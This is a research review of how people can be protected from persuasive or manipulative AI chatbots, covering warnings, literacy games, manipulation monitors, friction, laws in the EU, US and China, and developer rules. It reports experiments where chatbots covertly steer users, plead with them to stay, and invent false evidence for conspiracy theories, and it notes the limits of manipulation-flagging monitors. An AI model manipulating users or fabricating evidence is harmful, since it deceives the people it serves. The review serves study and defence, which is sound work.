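The best evidence on simple warnings comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and concerned housing policy. The second used xAI's Grok 4.5 and covered 15 subjects, including the minimum wage and the death penalty. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

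The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 per cent, with a margin of error from 36.8 to 59.5. Without it, views moved 8.42 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot was arguing, so the reduction in points is:

0.481 × 8.42 ≈ 4.05 points

That leaves a shift of about 4.4 points. But when Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got only 2.06 points, probably because the larger first experiment, in which the warning removed 1.8 points, had more weight in that average. The 8.42-point shift may also overstate how much the chatbot persuaded people, because it usually argued against their initial view, and people who give a strong answer often give a milder one when asked again. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the true effect than the percentage suggests.

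In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue. Their views changed 3.5 points less than the control group's, compared with 3.2 points less for people who read only the general warning. The difference could easily be chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from naming the side. The estimated drop in general trust in AI was 0.8 points out of 100, too small to distinguish from zero, and the margin of error excludes a drop of much more than 2.

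*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a similar result from 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign:

| Notice shown | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "You are talking to an AI" | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim, methods and instructions | 6.3 |

People who saw the full notice reported arguing back more but were not detectably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so the notice didn't work by making them give up on the conversation. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model, though the researchers asked about arguing back only after measuring opinions. The full notice also revealed several things at once, including an instruction to hide the chatbot's aim, and nobody knows which mattered.

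These results seem to conflict with Costello and colleagues' finding that a warning did not detectably reduce an AI's persuasiveness when it argued against conspiracy theories. Their test may have been too imprecise to detect even a halving of the AI's effect. Warnings may also be less effective when the evidence is lopsided. Orchinik and Rand note that their political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, which gave sceptical listeners counterarguments to use.

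### Labels that only identify the AI

The notice that only identified the chatbot as an AI, the kind of disclosure EU law now requires, probably failed because people already knew. In all three British groups, at least 98 per cent knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30 per cent of those who had seen no notice remembered seeing one.

In one experiment, AI labels made little difference even on written text, where the author is less obvious. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI had written every message. Some participants were told this, others were told that the author was a human expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points. The AI label made a difference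 of 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of 2 points or more.

Other studies have found that labels make people judge a text somewhat less favorably. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people considered content less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But a text can change people's opinions even if they rate it lower, so ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for measuring opinions before and after people read the text.

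### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Training takes more effort than reading a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate model answers, then choose between two acceptable replies to earn a reward. They also see examples of manipulation and write persuasive messages about losing weight, which resembles active inoculation.

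The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" options. No real money changed hands.

| | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the game | Average pledge per person (video) | Average pledge per person (game) |
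|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% | $47 | $50 |
| Money for no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% | $20 | $11 |
| Featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% | n/a | n/a |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% | n/a | n/a |

The overall reduction is barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.045), and none of the three reductions is reliable on its own. Players may have become more selective, judging by the average pledges, which count people who gave nothing as zero. The average pledge to the charity did not fall, while the average pledge to the chatbot with no cause fell by almost half. But only 11 people in each group gave that chatbot anything, so a few generous or stingy individuals could have produced the difference.

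The game raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. But Fan and colleagues found that people with higher scores were no harder to persuade, and that the increase in literacy did not explain the game's effect. Trust in AI did not explain it either, and fell by similar amounts in both groups. The game made people more confident that they could explain how AI is trained, but had no detectable effect on their confidence that they could notice or prevent AI's influence.

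The game may have worked mainly as a long warning, with its examples of manipulation putting people on guard regardless of what they learned about word prediction. If so, a paragraph that takes half a minute to read might work as well with much less effort. The experiments used such different tasks, though, that their results can't be compared directly.

### When a warning blocks the truth

A defence that makes people resist all persuasion would also make them less likely to correct their mistaken beliefs. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view.

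Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Everything was true, but the choice of facts made Altman look like an opponent to both groups.

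Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief was 34 per cent without a warning and 22 per cent with the strongest one. Like the British participants, people who were warned argued back more. They also trusted AI in general slightly less and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again.

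A fourth group read an even-handed notice saying that AI can be biased despite its makers' efforts, and that people should treat it as a helpful tool rather than a final authority. The notice had no detectable effect. Many chatbots carry similar reminders that they can make mistakes. People seem to become more resistant when they have reason to think a chatbot is taking sides, and such reminders don't give them one.

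Whether a general warning does more good than harm therefore depends on how often chatbots mislead people. Suppose someone has 100 conversations that each move their beliefs by 10 points, towards the truth in 90 cases and away from it in 10. The net movement is 800 points towards the truth. A general warning that halves every shift reduces this to 400, while one that halves only the 10 misleading shifts raises it to 850. In this example, the general warning would help only if most conversations were misleading, which might be true of political canvassing but is unlikely for everyday questions.

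### Software that flags manipulation

In principle, a tool that monitors the conversation could warn people only when they need it. At least two human trials have tested such tools. In the first, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking the tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim.

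Without the tool, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing. With it, they moved 3.3 points. This 78 per cent reduction is the largest effect of any defence described here, but it depended on information that would not be available in ordinary use. The chatbot had to write down which tactic it was about to use, and the tags came from those notes. When two of the researchers tried to identify manipulative replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's judgements hardly matched either researcher's. Much of the benefit may also have come from the opening notice, since simple warnings halve persuasion without any tags and no group saw the notice alone.

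Even with the tags, about 40 per cent of users' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. Users who went along with the chatbot more often tended to shift their views further, though they may have gone along because they already found it convincing.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog beside the chat that barks when a separate language model flags a possible use of one of five manipulative tactics, such as flattery, favouring a brand or pretending to have human memories. In the trial, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics at ten fixed points.

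| Help from the watchdog | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alerts had a statistically significant effect. In one test, the chatbot promoted a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than its neighbour. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those who received dismissible alerts. The effect of the briefings, a form of inoculation, narrowly missed statistical significance. With 30 people in each group, the trial was too small to establish that alerts work better than briefings, or that requiring a reply makes alerts less effective.

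Alerts changed people's behaviour but didn't make them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. They followed 77 per cent of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4 per cent. This doesn't prove that the flattery worked, because nobody received the same suggestions without it.

The watchdog's main weakness is false alarms. In the group with dismissible alerts, it caught about 87 per cent of the planned manipulation but also flagged 23 per cent of the other replies. That was tolerable when more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If only one reply in 100 were manipulative, the watchdog would flag about 9 manipulative replies and 224 harmless ones in every 1,000. Only one alert in 26 would then be justified, and most people would soon switch it off.

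A tool could instead offer a second opinion, for example by having another AI argue the opposite case. No human trial appears to have tested this against a persuasive chatbot. The nearest evidence is an earlier evaluation of live fact-checking, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. The fact-checking helped people tell truth from falsehood, but when it was wrong, it could steer them away from accurate information.

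### Lasting protection, attachment and ordinary advice

All these experiments measured people's responses during the session or straight after it, so they can't show whether a warning still helps days later. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* raises the possibility that people will get used to such notices. This already happens in computer security, where people learn to ignore repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this down. For political opinions, lasting protection may matter less than it seems, because most of the persuasion fades within months anyway, and protection matters most just before a decision that is hard to reverse.

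None of the trials tested attachment, and there is little reason to expect these defences to work on it. Someone can miss a chatbot without having misunderstood its intentions. Komissarov concedes that the course deals better with mistakes in using AI than with feelings about it, and calls the idea that technical understanding reduces attachment speculative. Knowledge also protects only partly against flattery. In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, knowing about sycophancy made a user's delusional spirals rarer but did not prevent them. Among real people, warning labels did not reliably change how strongly they felt that they were right.

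Unnoticed deference is a different problem because there may be no persuasive aim to disclose. Anthropic's coding agent had consistent preferences even when nobody had assigned it any. In that case, a notice that it was trying to change the analyst's mind would have been false. The watchdog trial comes closest to testing this kind of influence, since its participants were getting ordinary help and rarely flagged anything. But there too, the researchers had planned the steering.

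The timing of disclosure probably matters as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with a chatbot's help and learned only afterwards which ones were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the version of the chatbot. Some may have kept the book because they liked it. But learning where a suggestion came from seems to change few people's minds once they have made a choice and have their own reasons for it.

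## Do pauses, usage limits and legal duties reduce harm?

Warnings, training and alerts all depend on people acting on what they learn. Friction is a deliberate obstacle, such as a pause, reminder or limit, that slows people down or interrupts their use of a chatbot. Some kinds can protect people who see no danger at all. The main forms address different weaknesses:

- Break reminders interrupt long sessions, to counter attachment and dependence.
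- Time limits and age limits end or prevent use, mainly to protect children.
- Delays before payments give people time to think when a false deadline or a scammer is pressing them.
- Prompts to decide first make users give their own answer before they see the AI's, which should reduce unnoticed deference.
- Shorter or slower replies leave people with fewer claims to check.

The most direct evidence supports making replies shorter and slower, which removed an AI's advantage over coached debaters. These limits would also make a chatbot less useful for everything else, since few people would wait a minute and a half for everyday help such as a recipe.

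### Reminders and short waits

No published trial appears to have tested break reminders in chatbots, although New York, California and China all require some kind of reminder. The nearest evidence is indirect because it concerns phones. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on regretted social media use, describes two earlier experiments. In one, 280 people used One Sec, a tool that makes users wait briefly when they open an app, then lets them turn back. They opened the apps 57 per cent less often over six weeks. In the other, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the reduction shrank over two weeks.

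Timing may explain part of the difference. One Sec interrupts people before they start, whereas a break reminder arrives during a conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study which found that people tend to disregard warnings that interrupt another task, but disregard far fewer when the same warnings come at a quieter moment. Motivation probably matters too. People who agree to use a tool like One Sec may already want to cut down, unlike a teenager who wants to keep talking.

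A reminder after three hours of continuous use also misses many heavy users. Someone who talks to an AI companion for 50 minutes, four times a day, uses it for 3 hours and 20 minutes a day but never sees the reminder.

### Limits on time

The best evidence on limits comes from Zhao and colleagues' trial, which found that two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely. The trial tested a much stronger restriction than a daily limit. Participants agreed to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, and software blocked more than 30 AI assistants. They worked about as long as the control group, but the researchers did not measure how much they got done.

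Two findings from the trial weaken the case for limits on daily hours. People who normally used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from the block, although those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. A daily limit might therefore miss the people it would help most. The block also had no clear effect on later habits. Two weeks after it ended, people who had been blocked reported using AI less than the control group did, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not detectably differ between the two groups.

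Sudden restrictions can hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, summarises the case of a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. After an update made it colder, the user felt rejected and something like grief, and stopped using it. Stopping may have been good for this person, and this is only one post, but the case is a reason to introduce restrictions gradually.

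### Pausing before a payment or a decision

The nearest evidence on payment delays comes from computer security. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which screens that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. A delay should work best against false urgency, because the supposed deadline passes and nothing happens. It should work less well against romance scams, where the scammer has had weeks to win the victim's trust and can keep persuading the victim during the delay. A call from the bank with new information would probably help such a victim more than the delay.

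"Cognitive forcing" prompts make people think before accepting an AI's answer. They might have helped the data analysts in Anthropic's experiment, whose agent usually stated its preference before they had formed one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that in earlier experiments on single decisions, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the AI's reasoning did. But in a study where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three versions of it failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. Shaw and Nave's puzzles suggest that these people most need the help. Cognitive forcing may not suit conversations either, since the watchdog alerts that required a written reply did no better than the ones people could dismiss.

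Many people also find deciding first annoying. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong, but often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Companies competing for users therefore have a reason to leave such measures out, which is an argument for making them compulsory. However, deciding first can make people less accurate if the AI is better than they are, as when radiologists overrode a tool that outperformed most of them. Requiring people to decide first makes more sense for a few consequential choices than for every question.

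### The European Union's definition of manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the elements of the ban, all of which must be present:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
3. They appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and cause a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
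4. The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The European Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The words "or effect" in the final text extend the law to systems that do this by accident. A company can therefore break the law even if its chatbot's guilt trips emerged from training without anyone choosing them.

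The third element requires evidence of what people would have done otherwise, which randomised experiments can provide for groups but not for individuals. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment on purchases, an agent's hidden aim raised the share of people who switched to a harmful option from 28 to 61 per cent. If the hidden aim deterred nobody from switching, it caused 33 of every 61 switches, but nobody could identify which ones.

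The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what researchers have measured. Such harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The "one more thing" message in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment took up less than a minute and a half of people's time. That delay is hardly significant harm, but an AI companion that kept a depressed user awake every night with the same message might cause it.

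A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. EPR, a European network of disability organisations, notes that this ban also requires significant harm. Grief and loneliness aren't on the list, so a recently bereaved man would probably have to rely on the general ban unless he was also old, disabled or poor.

Penalties became available on 2 August 2025. The Commission has also issued guidelines on the bans, but Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out that they are not binding. A separate, voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code mainly addresses manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which is closer to Linch's worry than to AI companions that plead with users.

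### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

Twelve American states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to sources of help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

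New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must tell users that they are not communicating with a human when a conversation starts and at least every three hours after that. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) does not require these notices to mention a break, although the governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, presents them as a way to "interrupt extended use". The notices probably give most users no new information, like the one that failed in the British experiment. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, as the law firm Manatt explains in *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, but users cannot sue.

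California's SB 243 requires a break reminder at least every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A new California law from September 2026, SB 1119, deletes the duties toward known minors, including the break reminder, according to CalMatters (2026). From July 2027, companies will instead have to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and submit to independent audits.

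Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the bills signed that month also limit chatbot sessions. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of one bill, AB 2023, describes default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, which only a parent could change.

New York's second law, *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026), goes further. It prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature for users under 18, including suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, implying a personal relationship, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. The governor signed the law on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

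One of the prohibitions could backfire. A chatbot talking with a minor must not use personal information it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, including information about the minor's mental health. This makes it harder for a company to exploit a child's confidences. But the text contains no exception for safety, so if a 15-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday night and asks about painkillers on Tuesday, the chatbot apparently isn't allowed to connect the two.

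The law also affects adults, because companies must check that a user is not a minor before offering any prohibited feature. It covers most chatbots that hold open-ended conversations. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that the bill's definition would include homework tools and coding assistants. The final text exempts customer-service, research and technical tools if they can't discuss anything else, so a general-purpose chatbot that also helps with homework is not exempt.

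States can also use older laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such cases don't depend on a legal definition of a companion, but they usually come after the harm.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's measures on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to work assistants or customer service. According to the full translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), published by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, companies may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence and damage real relationships. They also may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Unlike the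 EU's ban, this rule does not require the harm to be significant.

The measures require companies to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and to show a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI if someone shows signs of excessive dependence. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, so the "one more thing" message, which is probably legal in Europe, looks illegal in China. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. If a user faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact.

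Some of these duties require a company to monitor conversations for signs of dependence or financial trouble, which creates sensitive records that scammers would want. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines reach 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a more serious threat to a large company than the fines.

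### How the duties compare with the evidence

| Duty | Where it applies | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI | All 12 US states, China | Did not reduce persuasion among British adults |
| Remind users after two or three hours | China, New York, California (known minors) | No chatbot trial found; smartwatch prompts lost some of their effect within two weeks |
| Let users leave at once | China | Manipulative goodbyes kept adults chatting for up to 82 seconds longer |
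| Do not flatter minors | New York from 2027 | Adults were less willing to apologise after agreement than after criticism |
| Do not use minors' older personal details | New York from 2027 | Memory had no detectable effect on adults' psychosocial health |
| Provide time limits for minors | China, California | Two weeks without AI made adults slightly less lonely |
| Intervene in major financial losses | China | No chatbot trial found; pauses before risky computer actions helped people decide |

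The duty to let users leave has the most closely matching evidence, because experiments tested the behaviour it forbids. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) also supports it, with interviews and diaries from 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion. They described companions that constantly urged them to stay and sometimes acted jealously. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, though, so they may not be typical users.

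The ban on flattery also has experimental support, but only from studies of adults. Legislators have gone furthest beyond the trial evidence on reminders and rules for children. The New York bill's sponsor says in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill* that it draws on "the most current research". That fairly describes the concerns behind the bill, but nobody has shown that removing the 12 features would make children safer.

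### Acting before there is proof

The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledges that the full effects on children of replacing human connection with AI are unknown, but its analysis of SB 1119 cites calls for "meaningful guardrails". The case for acting early is strongest when the possible harm is irreversible, as with suicide, and the measure imposes little burden. Letting people leave a conversation deprives them of nothing, so it needs less proof than a ban. Waiting for trials with children could also delay action indefinitely, since few ethics committees would let researchers assign a 13-year-old to a manipulative AI companion.

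Opponents can point to evidence that companions are less habit-forming than legislators assume. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a survey. In the chatbot group, 22 per cent had kept using the chatbot, while 62 per cent of the games group had kept playing. This is good evidence that a typical person doesn't get hooked quickly, but weak evidence about rare cases. If one user in 200 became dependent, there would be a 72 per cent chance that none of the 65 chatbot users did.

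Untested rules also have drawbacks. The American Innovators Network objected to California's AB 2023, arguing that it would burden start-ups disproportionately, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Children's Advocacy Institute thought the bill was too weak. An ineffective reminder may do no direct harm, but it can reassure parents and let a company present itself as responsible while its chatbot still sends children pleas to stay.

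Legislators could get some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to introduce a measure for randomly chosen users first. Suppose 10 per cent of a companion app's users have at least one three-hour session a month, and a reminder would reduce that to 9 per cent. A trial with about 14,000 users in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference, and a large app could run one within a month or two. Researchers would need to follow people for longer to learn whether they slept more, saw more of their friends or moved to another chatbot.

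## Can models be made to refuse manipulation and stay truthful?

Developers can also change the model so that users have less to resist. This would help most with influences people rarely notice, such as a false statistic or a slanted suggestion. Developers have to decide what the model shouldn't do, then train it to comply.

### What the developers' rules forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it would not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. An earlier version, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also barred models from helping with targeted manipulation of political views. It still allowed persuasive writing for a general audience, so a user could ask for an essay in favour of road charges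 but not for a message built around one neighbour's anxieties.

Other rules cover the model's own conduct. In February 2025, OpenAI said its models should avoid steering users to serve an agenda and should be objective by default. Users can override that default, for example by asking for a one-sided essay.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The new text warns against both optimising for a user's immediate approval and privately deciding what the user "really"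 wants. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it but should leave the decision to them.

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, a standard close to Noggle's test for manipulation. It also forbids creating false impressions through true but selective statements. These honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't count as lying. A company that builds a product on Claude may restrict what Claude discusses, but may not have it manipulate users.

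Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for dangerous capability, which a model reaches if it could "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind must judge that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company calls the threshold exploratory. The framework has no rule about flattery or one-sided essays, though Google has other policies for less severe risks.

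Suppose Dana's phone company instructs its chat assistant to invent a deadline for keeping her insurance. Under Anthropic's constitution, companies can't make Claude use false urgency on their customers. OpenAI's honesty rules also weigh against inventing the deadline. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't apply, because deceiving someone about a $9 insurance policy falls far short of severe harm.

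A written rule shows how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may not follow it. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. A later study found that such arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The arguments, rather than the authority of AI, seem to have changed people's minds.

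Those studies used AI to correct false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could spread them equally well. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

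The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

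Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about as good at spreading the conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

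In the first experiment, debunking produced more large changes in belief than promotion did, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16 per cent moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Promotion moved many people slightly towards thinking the theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to give it up.

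People rated the model's arguments as stronger, and found it more informative and less adversarial, when it misled them by promoting the theory than when it debunked it. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. This may be partly because the debunking model had to contradict something they found half plausible, but users' ratings are still a poor way to detect a dishonest model.

Promoting a theory had much less effect on people's willingness to share it than on their belief in it. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. The three models that readily promoted the theories raised it by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically reliable. People may be more careful about what they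 say publicly, where a mistake could embarrass them.

Costello and colleagues also examined who was easiest to persuade. People who trusted AI more were persuaded more in both directions, and frequent users of AI were persuaded less. Age and politics were not reliably associated with how much people were persuaded. This is further evidence against treating old age as a sign of gullibility, at least for this kind of persuasion.

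### Undoing the damage

After each conversation in which the model promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had been 99 per cent sure about the chemicals was 10 per cent sure afterwards.

This is encouraging, but few people deceived by a chatbot would get such help. The correction came within minutes, from a system that had the earlier conversation and could answer it claim by claim. Someone misled at home would have to suspect a problem before seeking a correction. Participants also learned that the first model had deceived them, which may have been enough to make them discount everything it had told them.

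It is also unclear how long either effect would have lasted. Wardle and colleagues (2026) criticise research on AI and false beliefs for relying mostly on short-term changes in attitude. The 2024 study answers part of that criticism for debunking because it followed participants for two months, but the researchers could hardly leave people believing a falsehood for that long to test whether the belief lasted.

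### What an instruction to be accurate does

The third experiment added a simple safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion became much less effective, while debunking worked about as well as before.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations, the model did not promote the theory at all. It often began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but less persuasively. The average in those conversations must have been about 7.8 points:

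0.852 × 7.8 + 0.148 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.5

Each of the two changes accounts for roughly half of the drop from the standard model's 11.9 points. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment instead of randomly assigning people to models with and without the instruction.

David Rand, who worked on these experiments, suspects the arguments may be weaker because a chatbot pushed to make more and more factual claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up others, AIhub reports. If he is right, a model that has to stay truthful will have fewer claims to make for a weak case than for a strong one, which would give the truth an advantage it lacked in the first two experiments.

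An instruction like this protects people only if the company wants its chatbot to be truthful, because whoever writes the system prompt can leave the instruction out.

### Four models and the same request

A model that refuses to mislead people even when instructed to would offer stronger protection. The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, tested four of the most capable models at the time. All had their normal safeguards, but the prompt allowed them to invent evidence.

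| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Costello and colleagues say GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theory, which is a little generous, since it tried to do so in about one conversation in five. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and declined to do either in 15.6 per cent. Even so, the contrast with the other three models is very large and shows that a highly capable model can resist this kind of misuse. The experiment doesn't show which part of OpenAI's training was responsible, or whether GPT-5.2 would have resisted equally well on subjects other than conspiracy theories.

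Claude's result shows how far conduct can depart from a written rule. Anthropic had published its constitution shortly before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The exemption for persuasive writing doesn't obviously apply, because the instruction came from the researchers, not the person Claude was persuading. Claude may have treated the exercise as role-play, but the participants could not have known that.

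Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking says little about which company's models are safest now.

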